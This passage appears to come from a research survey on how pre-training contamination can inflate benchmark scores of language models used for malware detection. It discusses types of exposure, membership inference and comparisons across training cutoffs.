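*Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), a study of models for source code, distinguishes four forms of exposure, in which the pre-training data contain only a test item's input, only its answer, both but unpaired, or both as a pair. For a malware detector, the source code of an open-source utility on a public site would be an input without an answer. An analyst's report that quotes a program's code and calls it a password stealer would be a matching pair, which is a more direct form of leakage. The study's researchers controlled the exposure by training models from scratch with chosen test data added to the pre-training data, which nobody outside the developer can do with a commercial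 model.

Researchers have more control over pre-training data when they use smaller models. Li and colleagues pre-trained Pack-ALM themselves and kept its pre-training programs out of the test. Hendler and colleagues pre-trained their detector on 368,000 public PowerShell scripts to teach it how words in the language relate, then trained it on labelled scripts. They left the test scripts out of pre-training but removed duplicates only among the labelled scripts, so a public module that administrators also ran could have been in both the pre-training data and the test.

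When a model's pre-training data are secret, researchers can try to infer what they contained. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in membership inference on source code, in which participants estimate from a model's internal behaviour whether it was trained on a given file. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it does not work on models available only as an online service. Even if the result for a file is negative, the model may have been trained on another version of the same program.

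Another option is to compare a model's scores on programs from before and after its training cutoff. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for language models that simulate attacks on computer systems, found that models did not consistently score higher on vulnerabilities published before their cutoff. For malware, the comparison should use the date a program first appeared, because a version released after the cutoff may be almost identical to one in the pre-training data. Newer malware may also be harder to detect, so a lower score on it would not by itself show that the model had memorised older programs.

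No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much pre-training exposure raises scores in malware detection or other analysis of compiled programs. Such exposure is a concern for Basciano and colleagues' detector. Its test malware dates from 2020, and many of its benign files come from open-source collections, so the language model's pre-training data could well have included the source code of some of these programs or published analyses of the malware. The descriptions leave out file names and hashes but still contain strings and decompiled code, from which the model might recognise a program. Testing the detector on programs that first appeared after the model's cutoff would reduce the uncertainty, if the researcher also excludes forks and repacked copies of older programs.
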